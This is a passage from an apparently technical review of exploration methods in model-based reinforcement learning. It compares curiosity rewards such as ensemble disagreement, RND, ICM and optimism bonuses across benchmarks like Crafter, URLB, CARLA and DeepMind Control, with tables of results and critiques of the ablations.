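Attractors would create a different gap, in places several unfamiliar steps away. In the corridor of ten rooms, the anticipatory agent received an imagined reward of 1 for each of the three unexplored doors, so its best plan was to walk to the end. Suppose that after the first of these doors, its model's predictions drift back to familiar rooms. Every plan that goes through that door now scores 1, whether it continues or turns back. An agent that keeps one plan for the whole episode would have no reason to continue past room 8 and would lose much of its advantage over the reactive agent. An agent that replans after every step would recover, because on entering room 8 it would start a new rollout from a real observation,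 and the next door would again be uncertain.

Surprise detects some of the changes that disagreement misses. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, it rose with the slippery floor, the gripping pusher and the shove, though neither signal responded when they made the pusher's arm sluggish. Surprise is a reactive reward, so it would not have led the agent to the ice. But an agent rewarded for both surprise and disagreement would have a reason to return after its first visit. It would also be exposed to the noisy-television problem.

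## Comparisons that change one part of the agent

Khan and Šiljak measured how well disagreement tracks physical errors, but not how much a better signal would help an exploring agent. Papers that introduce an exploration method rarely show this either, because they usually change the signal and the planner together. For example, the March 2025 version of *InDRiVE* gave a DreamerV3 driving agent a disagreement reward instead of a task reward, added a penalty for large steering angles, and compared the result only with DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 agents trained on the driving tasks. The new agent had higher success rates after fewer training steps, but an RND or ICM reward might have done as well.

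Comparing MAX with JDRX, and Plan2Explore with its one-step version, is more informative because both agents in each pair use the same kind of reward. Other studies are designed to change only the planner or only the reward.

### One reward, with and without search

In 2023, *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* compared a version of MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same network architecture and received the same RND reward. The Q-learning agent learns from real experience and does no simulation.

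MuZero's model predicts the reward, the value and the likely action at each imagined step, but not images. Before every real move, the agent simulates 50 paths through the model. Measuring novelty requires a real observation, so the agent computes the RND error after each real step and trains the model to predict it. MuZero therefore searches for predicted novelty, while the Q-learning agent learns from measured novelty. Exploration got worse when the researchers ran RND's predictor on the model's imagined states instead of on encoded observations.

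A MuZero agent and a Q-learning agent each explored the survival game Crafter for 150 million steps without any reward from the game. By the end, MuZero had clearly higher success rates on the game's 22 achievements. The researchers then trained agents for 1 million steps with the game's normal reward and no novelty bonus. The two agents' networks share most of their parts, so either kind of agent could start from what the other had learned, except that a Q-learning explorer has no dynamics model to pass on.

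| Explored with | Practised with | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The final reward is roughly the number of different achievements the agent unlocks in an episode at the end of training. The score combines the success rates on all 22 achievements over the whole training period, and it gives more weight to gains on achievements the agent rarely unlocks. Going from 0% to 10% on one achievement counts about twenty times as much as going from 80% to 90%.

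Using MuZero in both phases gave the best result by a wide margin. It also beat DreamerV3, which scored 14.5 after learning the game from scratch in 1 million steps, but a lead of 1.9 points is small for 150 million extra steps. The researchers deliberately set no limit on exploration data, so the experiment compares two explorers and does not show a reduction in total real experience.

The mixed pairings are harder to interpret. When the practising agent used Q-learning, exploring with MuZero raised the score from 6.7 to 8.8 but lowered the final reward from 6.9 to 5.0. An agent that performs well at first and then gets worse would produce this pattern, since the score includes early episodes and the final reward does not. The researchers suggest that the dynamics model contains useful information that a Q-learning agent cannot use.

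They repeated the comparison on RoboDesk, where a simulated arm handles objects on a desk. The desk is the same in both phases, and only the reward is new. Over nine tasks and three seeds, agents that had explored with MuZero consistently did better than those that had explored with Q-learning. They also learned faster than a MuZero agent that started from scratch, but ended up no better. The benefit was largest on harder tasks, such as lifting a ball or taking a block off the table, and small on easy ones, such as opening a drawer.

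The results were less favourable on Meta-World, another set of robot-arm tasks. The agents explored ten environments and then practised in five others that contained unfamiliar objects. Exploring first with MuZero gave a small lead over starting from scratch, but only for about the first 20 million frames of practice. Exploring first with Q-learning was worse than starting from scratch. The researchers suspect that only knowledge about the arm carried over, and that this was not enough.

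### Why the gain is not all anticipation

Search gives MuZero an advantage unrelated to novelty, because the agent trains its policy to imitate the outcome of the search, which can improve the policy whatever the reward is. There was no novelty to anticipate during practice, yet among the agents that had explored with Q-learning, those that practised with MuZero reached a higher final reward than those that practised with Q-learning (9.3 against 6.9). Their score was slightly lower (6.2 against 6.7).

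The two agents also differed in how far ahead they learned to predict, five steps for MuZero and one for the Q-learning agent, which may have taught MuZero more about how the game works. The Q-learning agent's value estimates also take distant novelty into account. To isolate the effect of anticipation, researchers would have to keep MuZero and shorten its search, as Sekar and colleagues did with Plan2Explore's rollouts. The Crafter experiment does show that an agent that plans can explore better than one that doesn't, given the same kind of reward and the same number of real steps.

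The researchers also tested which parts of the MuZero explorer were useful for practice in Crafter by starting from the complete agent and resetting its parts one after another. Resetting the network heads that predict rewards, values and actions from imagined states lowered performance a little, and resetting the dynamics model lowered it further. Resetting the policy also lowered performance, while resetting the predictions of reward and value for the current state made no difference. The researchers conclude that systems that transfer only a world model, such as Plan2Explore, might do better if they also transferred the exploration policy.

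### Eight rewards in one learner

The opposite experiment keeps the learner and changes the reward. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), did this for eight intrinsic rewards, including ICM, RND and ensemble disagreement. Its agents explore without a task for up to 2 million steps, then train on a task for 100,000 steps. The benchmark has twelve tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The reference score comes from an agent that trains on the task itself for 2 million steps.

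The learner in these tests was model-free, so none of the agents simulated future states. The best rewards reached only 40% to 70% of the reference score, and no reward was best in every case. On average, two rewards for visiting states far from those already seen did best when agents learned from joint readings, while ICM did best when they learned from images. In nine of 18 comparisons, longer exploration either did not improve the later practice or made it worse.

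How well a signal worked depended heavily on what the agent could observe. These are average scores over the four tasks for the four-legged robot, with 2 million steps of exploration and ten seeds:

| Reward during exploration | From joint readings | From images |
|---|---|---|
| None (practice only) | 254 | 224 |
| ICM | 203 | 325 |
| Disagreement | 673 | 197 |
| RND | 671 | 381 |

With joint readings as input, disagreement and RND made the agent more than twice as good as practice alone, and ICM made it worse. With images, disagreement fell below practice alone and ICM rose above it. A ranking of signals on one kind of observation is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another. Disagreement may have done poorly with images because the model-free agent had to learn image features while it explored, and an ensemble that predicts changing features may produce a poor signal. Laskin and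 colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The same benchmark with a world model

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* kept URLB's tasks and step limits but replaced the model-free learner with DreamerV2. The study changed the learner, the reward and the way the agent adapts to a task in separate steps, so their effects can be compared:

| Agent | Share of the reference score |
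|---|---|
| Model-free, no exploration phase | 17.7% |
| Model-free, disagreement | 39.0% |
| Dreamer, no exploration phase | 28.2% |
| Dreamer, disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 76.6% |
| The same, with improved adaptation | 88.9% |
| The same, with Latent Bayesian Surprise as the reward | 93.6% |

With disagreement as the reward, switching from the model-free learner to Dreamer added 38 points. Switching from disagreement to Latent Bayesian Surprise, which rewards new images that shift the latent state from its predicted value, added 5 points. The model-free and Dreamer percentages use reference scores that differ by at most 22% on any task, which is too little to explain the 38 points.

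Much of that gain may come from keeping the world model rather than from looking ahead during exploration. The parts transferred from a model-free agent are its policy, value network and image encoder, which all depend on a novelty reward that disappears when the task begins. A world model describes the environment, so it stays useful when the reward changes. When the researchers tested which parts of the Dreamer agent to reuse, the world model made the largest difference. Reusing the value network always hurt performance, because it had learned to predict the novelty reward instead of the task reward.

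The exploration policy helped slightly with the walker and a lot with the four-legged robot, whose tasks give a reward at almost every step. It hurt in the arm tasks, where the agent earns a reward only near a target. The researchers observed that exploration policies often move the arm far from its starting position and so away from the target. Making the rewarded area smaller increased the harm. The advice from the MuZero experiment to keep the exploration policy therefore applies only when the task rewards movements similar to those the policy already makes.

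Unlike in the model-free tests, exploring for longer helped. Results improved with every group of rewards as exploration continued to 2 million steps, and the researchers' full method kept improving until about 4 million. But on the arm tasks, random actions worked better than most curiosity rewards. The signal could make little difference there, as on the easier tasks in Plan2Explore's tests.

### Twenty-four rewards in imagination

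The largest of these comparisons, a November 2026 study by Keller and colleagues, compared 24 intrinsic rewards in the same Dreamer agent. Nine of them reward surprise, uncertainty or learning progress, four reward visiting rare states, and eleven reward the agent for reliably controlling outcomes, for example by learning skills with clearly different results.

The agent earns all of these rewards in imagination, so signals that originally needed a real outcome have to be adapted. The URLB follow-up calculated ICM, RND and Latent Bayesian Surprise on real images, then trained a network to predict those rewards for imagined states. Keller and colleagues instead calculated each reward directly on the world model's latent states.

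Calculated this way, "prediction error" is in effect the disagreement between two networks that learned from the same data. Suppose the agent considers opening a new door. A small predictor predicts the value 5 for some feature of the next room, while the world model's imagined value is 3. The agent earns a reward for the gap of 2, even though it has never seen the room and the true value may be 9. This may partly explain why plain prediction error came so close to ensemble disagreement in the study's averages.

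The imagined version probably still has the noisy-television problem. A world model that has learned that a screen shows static will generate random static, and the predictor still cannot predict the next picture. Keller and colleagues did not add noise to their environments, so their results don't show how the rewards compare when noise is present. In the noisy grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, exploring with a prediction-error reward left the world model with a far higher error than moving at random did.

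On 25 simulated control tasks, disagreement was among the best signals after 1 million steps of exploration with joint readings as input. CIG, which subtracts uncertainty already counted earlier in a rollout, and Never Give Up (NGU) performed about as well. NGU multiplies RND's novelty by a measure of how different the current state is from recent ones. With many of the signals, agents did as well as one trained on the task, so results on these tasks don't show which of the best signals is better.

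The rewards differed more clearly on Craftax. After 5 million steps of exploration from images and no practice on the task, plain prediction error did very well, and the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many of the rewards for rare states or distinct skills offered no benefit, although they had beaten random exploration on the control tasks. Keller and colleagues suspect that the skill rewards scale badly to images because they depend on estimating how much information a skill carries about what the agent sees.

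After practice, NGU was the best Craftax explorer. In imagination, its short-term memory covers only the current 15-step rollout, so a plan that returns to a state it has just left earns little reward. This should discourage the loops that MAX sometimes planned. Joseph and colleagues also tried to discourage such loops with CIG.

The study also compared simple rewards with more elaborate versions. The numbers below are average gains over learning a task from scratch, as a percentage of the score of a task-trained agent. They cover nine settings, which combine three tests with three kinds of world model:

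| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 19.8% | CIG | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% | NGU | 23.8% |
| Distance to similar past states (APT) | −1.7% | The same idea with learned clusters (Proto-RL) | 25.8% |

Added complexity helped in two of these cases and hurt in the other. CIG's result contrasts with the tests by Joseph and colleagues, where CIG explored faster than Plan2Explore in several environments and the two agents differed only in their reward. In the larger study, the two rewards also differed in how their ensembles were trained, and the score measured later performance on tasks instead of exploration. Keller and colleagues warn that complexity alone can't be blamed, because features and settings also differed.

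Among these rewards, Proto-RL had the highest average, although it does not estimate uncertainty about the dynamics. It rewards the agent for reaching states far from stored examples in a learned feature space. Proto-RL and the simpler related method differ by 27.5 points, while RND and disagreement differ by only 0.3. How a reward is implemented can therefore matter more than whether it measures novelty or uncertainty.

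The kind of world model also changed the ranking. Keller and colleagues tested one model that rebuilds each image and two that learn to match compact features. When the agent worked from images, curiosity generally worked best with the rebuilding model. In another test, agents explored from joint readings in an environment where a walker normally learns to stand, then practised running. One of the feature-matching models worked best there. With that model, ICM saved the most practice steps, and RND gave the highest score after a fixed amount of practice.

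After 1 million steps in a simulated kitchen, no agent opened the hinged cabinet, whichever exploration signal it used. The RND agent opened the microwave in every test, and only the Proto-RL agent succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

### Three rewards in one driver

The December 2025 version of *InDRiVE* compared disagreement, ICM and RND in the same DreamerV3 agent, which the earlier version had not done. It used the same world model, data handling and number of steps for each. The agents explored one town in CARLA, a driving simulator, for 500,000 steps. They saw images with colours marking each object's type, and chose from three steering angles and three throttle settings, with no brake.

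The researchers then tested the agents on four routes in that town and in an unfamiliar one. In the test without practice, the exploration policy itself drove the car. For lane following and collision avoidance, they froze the world model and trained a new task policy for 10,000 steps. Average success rates in the unfamiliar town, over five training seeds, were:

| Test | Disagreement | ICM | RND | Trained on the task |
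|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 73.2% | 48.6% | 55.8% | not run |
| Lane following | 93.7% | 79.6% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Collision avoidance | 94.8% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 88.4% |

Disagreement had its largest lead without practice. Its score also fell the least between the familiar town and the new one, by 2.5 points, compared with 14.0 for ICM and 12.7 for RND. After practice, its lead over RND shrank to 6 points in collision avoidance, and it fell slightly behind RND in lane following.

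Part of the lead without practice may come from how episodes end, which was at the first collision or crossed lane marking. Laskin and colleagues point out that ending an episode when a robot falls gives it information about the task during supposedly reward-free training, and the same applies to a car that crashes. The three rewards also gave different incentives to avoid crashing. As the paper defines it, the disagreement reward is a variance and never negative, so the agent always loses future reward by crashing. The ICM and RND rewards are measured against their running averages, which makes them negative in familiar situations, and an agent whose rewards average about zero loses little by crashing. Giving all three rewards the same scaling would show how much of the lead comes from the signal itself.

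Each task-trained agent had 510,000 real steps for its one task, so covering both tasks took 1.02 million. Each curious agent explored once for 500,000 steps and then practised each task for 10,000, for a total of 520,000. In the familiar town, the task-trained agent was still slightly better at lane following, at 100% against 97.6% for the disagreement agent. All the agents trained their policies in imagination, so the experiment does not measure how many steps the planning itself saved.

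## Seeking uncertainty when there is already a task

The curious drivers in CARLA explored for half a million steps before they received a task. Most agents have a task from their first step, which gives exploration a price. A step spent on something unfamiliar is a step not spent earning reward, and what the agent learns from it may have no bearing on the task. The usual compromise adds the two aims together:

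total reward = task reward + w · uncertainty

The agent then trains or searches in its world model with this total as the reward. The weight w determines how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of uncertainty, as λ does in SOMBRL.

### How the weight changes the plan

A delivery robot compares three plans in its world model. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Task reward | Uncertainty | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 2 |
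|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the usual route | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Try a new corridor that leads the right way | 8 | 4 | 8.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Look around the cellar | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

The robot takes the usual route if w is below 0.5, the corridor if w is between 0.5 and 1.33, and the cellar if w is higher. Multiplying the task rewards by ten would multiply both thresholds by ten, so a weight that suits one task can be useless or harmful in another. Too high a weight mostly wastes steps early on, because the uncertainty shrinks as the robot collects data. Once the cellar's uncertainty has fallen to 1, even a robot with w = 2 takes the corridor.

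Rewards are *sparse* when the agent receives them only rarely. If the robot has never completed a delivery, its model may predict a task reward of 0 for all three plans. Any positive weight on uncertainty then sends it to the cellar, without giving up any predicted reward. A *dense* reward, such as points for every metre in the right direction, already guides the robot, so an uncertainty bonus can help less and interfere more. Seeking uncertainty should therefore help most when rewards are sparse.

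### Uncertainty about reward

The robot may also go to the cellar when it is certain that nobody there is waiting for a parcel, because it can't predict where the boxes are. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with LOVE, an agent that seeks only uncertainty about its future reward.

LOVE trains five models, each with its own dynamics, reward predictor and value network. Each model predicts the total reward of a plan, and the plan's score is the average prediction plus β times the standard deviation. If all five models predict 0 for the cellar, its score is 0 whatever β is. If they predict 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 for the corridor, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so with β = 1 the corridor scores 10.8, compared with 10 for the usual route. LOVE collects data with a policy trained on this score, and trains another policy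 on the average alone for the final test. β starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 per episode.

To measure the effect of optimism, Seyde and colleagues ran the same agent with β fixed at 0. Its scores were 11% lower on average on four control tasks that they had made sparse by removing small rewards, and 12% lower on eight standard tasks. Most of the drop on the standard tasks came from one that also had sparse rewards, a version of swinging up a pole on a cart, where the score fell from 631 to 192. On the other seven, the average loss was about 4%. Scores also varied widely between runs.

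The LOVE experiments also tested Dreamer with a curiosity bonus for uncertain dynamics, similar to Plan2Explore's. Plain Dreamer scored 46% below LOVE on the sparsified tasks and 29% below it on the standard ones. With the bonus, the gap was 35% on both, so the bonus helped when rewards were sparse and hurt on the standard tasks. LOVE's models sample transitions at random in their rollouts, so part of the spread in their forecasts probably comes from this sampling.

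*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) applies a similar idea to agents that search at every move. Ordinary tree search treats the learned model as correct. The modified search also estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty and passes it up the tree with the values, so each candidate move has both a predicted value and a measure of how wrong that value might be. It favours moves whose value could plausibly be high, so an uncertain state many moves away raises the score of the first move toward it. The search is designed to exclude noise, but how well it does so depends on the uncertainty estimate.

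### An agent that adjusts the weight

Choosing w by hand for every task is tedious. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, built on a common rule for random exploration, in which the probability of an action grows with exp(Q/α). Q is the action's estimated value, and the temperature α controls how random the agent is. They add the expected information gain I to the exponent:

probability of action a ∝ exp(Q/α + I)

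Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 point more, while the other offers 1 unit more information. At α = 0.5, the ordinary rule picks the informative action 12% of the time and the new rule picks it 27% of the time. At α = 2, these rates rise to 38% and 62%. As α grows further, the ordinary rule's rate approaches 50% and the new rule's approaches 73%.

The practical algorithm weights randomness and information separately. The agent tunes the information weight during training, and with that weight at zero, the method reduces to the algorithm it extends. The information term is essentially OPAX's reward, so it distinguishes ignorance from noise as long as the noise is the same everywhere and the ensemble is reliable. The ensemble also predicts the task reward, so uncertainty about a state's reward counts too.

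MaxInfoRL agents learn their policies from real experience, without planning, and use the ensemble only to compute the bonus. Sukhija and colleagues combined the bonus with four algorithms that learn this way, including SAC, and report the highest performance on all their tasks, even those where exploration is hard.

### Disagreement as a bonus and as a warning

Newer world-model agents add a bonus of this kind alongside other improvements, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that remove only the bonus. *M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose world model turns every observation into a sequence of discrete symbols. Four small predictors forecast the next symbols. The bonus is the same divergence that MAX uses for discrete outcomes, averaged over the symbols, so it should fade for pure noise. The policy trains only in imagination, on a weighted sum of this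 bonus and the predicted task reward.

Cohen and colleagues removed the uncertainty bonus from M³ and tested it on eight Atari games and eight control tasks. Performance dropped in both groups, more so on the control tasks. They conclude that seeking uncertainty helps even where rewards are plentiful, which they find surprising because the budget was only 100,000 steps per game and 500,000 per control task. However, they chose the eight games from those where M³ had already improved most, so the ablation probably overstates the usual benefit. In Private Eye, a game with very sparse rewards, M³ scored 100.0 and the agent it builds on scored 99.6.

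Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, add five small predictors like Plan2Explore's to DreamerV3 and use their disagreement in two opposite ways. The agent adds a bonus based on this disagreement to the predicted task reward, but it also uses the disagreement to decide which imagined rollouts are too unreliable to learn from.

Disagreement normally grows along a rollout, so the filter keeps a running average and standard deviation of the disagreement for each imagined step. It flags a state whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step. For example, a disagreement of 2 is flagged at step 3 if the average there is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but not at step 12 if they are 2.0 and 0.5. The agent discards a rollout when at least a quarter of its states are flagged, which means at least four in a rollout of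 15 steps.

The filter detects only rollouts that are unusual compared with the others. If the model is wrong everywhere, the averages rise and the filter removes few rollouts. It also misses errors that the predictors share, such as those Berger and colleagues found in long rollouts.

Results after 100,000 steps of highway driving in CARLA, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Agent | Reward | Distance driven | Crash intensity |
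|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 m | 2,449 |
| Best other agent by reward | 413 | 426 m | 3,128 |
| Bonus and filter | 476 | 502 m | 3,064 |

The new agent drove further but crashed harder than DreamerV3. Liu and colleagues also tested the bonus and the filter separately on this task. Each beat DreamerV3, and the two together did best. They published this comparison only as learning curves, without giving a number for the bonus.

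On six image-based control tasks, the full agent averaged 608 against DreamerV3's 457. The researchers chose tasks on which DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from joint readings. The gain was smallest on the only task labelled sparse, swinging up a pole on a cart (756 to 790), and largest on spinning an object with a finger (401 to 757). If exploration explained the improvement, one would expect the sparse task to gain the most. A likely reason it didn't is that the filter also helps on tasks where the reward is easy to find. The researchers argue that disagreement is not affected by noise, but they added none in their tests.

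### Searching for entropy

Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Enter the Void*, avoid an ensemble altogether. Dreamer's world model predicts each latent state as a Gaussian, and they use the entropy of that Gaussian as the measure of uncertainty. At a planning step, the agent imagines 256 rollouts with its current policy and picks the one with the highest average of

w · entropy + (1 − w) · predicted reward

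A small additional policy chooses w and the plan length as the situation changes, whereas SENSEI adjusts its weights by state using a fixed rule. Another policy decides at every step whether to keep the current plan or make a new one, because an agent that replans constantly tends to abandon promising routes halfway.

Entropy does not distinguish what the model has yet to learn from randomness in the environment. Suppose a lever sends a ball to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent has seen this a thousand times. An ideal model would predict two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1. A single Gaussian has to cover both, so its standard deviation is about 1. Its entropy is then more than 3 bits higher than that of either peak, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. Sundar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the reward term to pull the agent away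 from such noise. This works least well when rewards are sparse, which is the case the method is meant for. The researchers also note the opposite problem, that a rare outcome the model has never seen adds no entropy.

The agent had to find three boxes in 3D mazes whose layout changed every episode. Once both had converged, it finished mazes 50% faster than Dreamer, and its policy took 60% as many real steps to converge. In the hardest mazes, where only one path leads to the boxes, episodes were 20% shorter. But the reward was not especially scarce, since the agent also earned points for exploring and for getting close to a box. It could also see a map of where it had been.

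The ablation compares the full planner with plain Dreamer and with a version that replans at every step. The full planner did best, which supports committing to a plan. All the planning versions could use entropy, so the comparison doesn't show how much the entropy term contributes. The learned weight stayed between the extremes throughout training, which is indirect evidence that both terms were useful.

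### Looking for a hidden fridge

An agent in a new maze has to look around the next corner to find out what is there, because earlier training can't tell it. Similarly, a robot searching for the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen can't learn its location from ten thousand other kitchens. The members of an ensemble trained on enough kitchens would agree on the probability of each location, so the robot would earn no bonus for disagreement, although it would still need to look around.

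Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, built a planner for such cases. Their world model is a single network that generates several possible futures for the same actions, and the variance between these futures is the uncertainty. The robot has a picture of its goal. Its planner tries 300 sequences of 25 actions, improves the best ones over 30 rounds, and looks for the lowest value of

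distance to the goal − β · variance

The variance includes all randomness that the model has learned. The paper justifies it as information gain by treating the random input that selects a future as the unknown to be discovered. By this reasoning, a fair coin toss yields one bit every time, whereas MAX gives a coin already known to be fair a utility of 0. Seeking this variance is sensible when the robot is uncertain where a fridge is, because seeing the fridge settles the question, but a television showing static would attract the robot for as long as it stayed on.

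The benefit depends on whether the goal is hidden. In simulated kitchens, the researchers measured how much of the fridge the robot could see at the start:

| Visible share of the fridge | Successes without the variance term | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50% to 80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80% to 95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% or more | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

When the fridge was in view, the term made the robot perform slightly worse, as the delivery example suggests. There were few episodes, and overall success rose only from 29 to 31 out of 39.

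In a large maze, the variance term appeared to raise the success rate by 6 or 7 percentage points, for example from 76.5% to 83.5%. The other large gain came from replacing a deterministic world model, which succeeded 64.5% of the time. Another set of runs on the same maze varied the number of imagined futures for two versions of the model. Across those six comparisons, the variance term's effect ranged from −1 to +7 points and averaged less than 2. Each figure comes from a single run, so 7 points is probably near the top of the true range.

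The robots learned their models from fixed recordings, such as 500 human demonstrations in the kitchens, and did not retrain them while acting. Seeking uncertainty helped the robots reach a goal, but it did not reduce the experience needed to learn a model.

### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds no bonus. It starts from the locked-door problem, which control theorists studied in the 1970s. In this problem, an agent that always follows the best policy for its current model may never see what the model gets wrong.

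Their remedy adapts a method from 1982, which biases the model itself toward higher rewards. After each imagined rollout, an extra training loss makes transitions slightly more probable if they led to more reward than expected, and slightly less probable if they led to less:

extra loss = −α · Σ A · log p(next state) − η · entropy of the predictions

A is the *advantage*, the amount by which an imagined outcome exceeded the agent's expectation. Policies commonly learn to prefer good actions in the same way. If the model gives a door with a reward behind it a 10% chance of opening, the loss slightly raises that predicted chance, and the policy becomes more likely to try the door. If the door stays shut, the ordinary training loss lowers the prediction again. Plentiful real data outweigh this optimistic bias, so it has the most influence where data are scarce, although nothing measures this.

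The method does not distinguish randomness in the environment from the model's lack of knowledge, so it would also make lucky rolls of a die look more likely. The optimism must therefore be mild. The agent did well on a cart-pole task with sparse rewards when α = 0.0001, but badly when α = 0.1. The method also needs some idea of where reward lies, because if the model predicts zero reward everywhere, there is no better outcome to favor.

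The rest of the agent was identical to DreamerV3, so the comparison isolates the new loss. These are average scores on control tasks over ten seeds, calculated from the paper's results for each task:

| Tasks | DreamerV3 | With optimistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint readings, 3 tasks labelled sparse | 546 | 594 |
| Joint readings, the other 16 | 703 | 726 |
| Images, 2 tasks labelled sparse | 383 | 417 |
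| Images, the other 17 | 787 | 787 |

The sparse tasks gained about 9%, and the others 3% or nothing.

The average gain on Atari is much larger, but almost all of it comes from two of the 26 games, Krull and Up N Down. With 100,000 steps per game, the average score relative to human players rose from 97% to 153%, and those two games account for nearly 54 points of the increase. Krull's average doubled because of a few very high scores, while its median fell from 8,955 to 7,215. In Private Eye, the average rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100, so the typical run did not improve. With 40 million steps, the optimistic agent scored almost twice as much as DreamerV3 on Private Eye.

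Mete and colleagues argue that their method saves computation by not estimating uncertainty. But their loss increased training time by 20% on one game, from 115 to 138 minutes. SOMBRL's ensemble increased Dreamer's training time by about half that percentage, though on a different setup.

### Learning less from uncertain predictions

WIMLE uses uncertainty for the opposite purpose. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, let an ensemble of seven models generate imagined transitions, which the agent mixes with real ones to train its policy. Real transitions count fully. An imagined transition has a weight of

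1 / (σ + 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions. With σ = 0 it counts fully, with σ = 1 it counts half, and with σ = 3 it counts a quarter. The agent receives no reward for visiting uncertain states, and no penalty either.

Each model can generate several outcomes for the same action, so σ² splits exactly into two parts. The variance between the models' average predictions is epistemic, and the average variance within each model is noise. Aghabozorgi and colleagues use the total, which would be a mistake for exploration but makes sense for deciding how much to trust a training example, since an example can be unreliable for either reason. They prove that positive weights don't change the values the agent should eventually learn, and that for a simple linear learner, weights proportional to 1/σ² give the most precise estimates. WIMLE's weights also fall as σ rises, but much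 more slowly. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 3 halves the weight, while weighting by 1/σ² would divide it by nine.

Across 40 simulated control tasks, the gains were largest for dogs and humanoids with many joints. WIMLE solved 8 of 14 tasks in a humanoid benchmark, compared with 5 for the best rival. On the humanoid running task, it needed fewer real steps than the strongest competitor, improving sample efficiency by more than 50%. When the researchers set all the weights to 1 on this task and changed nothing else, the agent learned more slowly in tests with five seeds, and early in training it could fall behind a version that used no model. With the original weights, the agent could use imagined rollouts of up to eight steps without much harm.

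An agent can save steps in the real environment by exploring where its model is uncertain, or by learning less from the model's predictions there. Liu and colleagues' method does both, and its filter alone also beat DreamerV3, so the whole saving can't be attributed to exploration.
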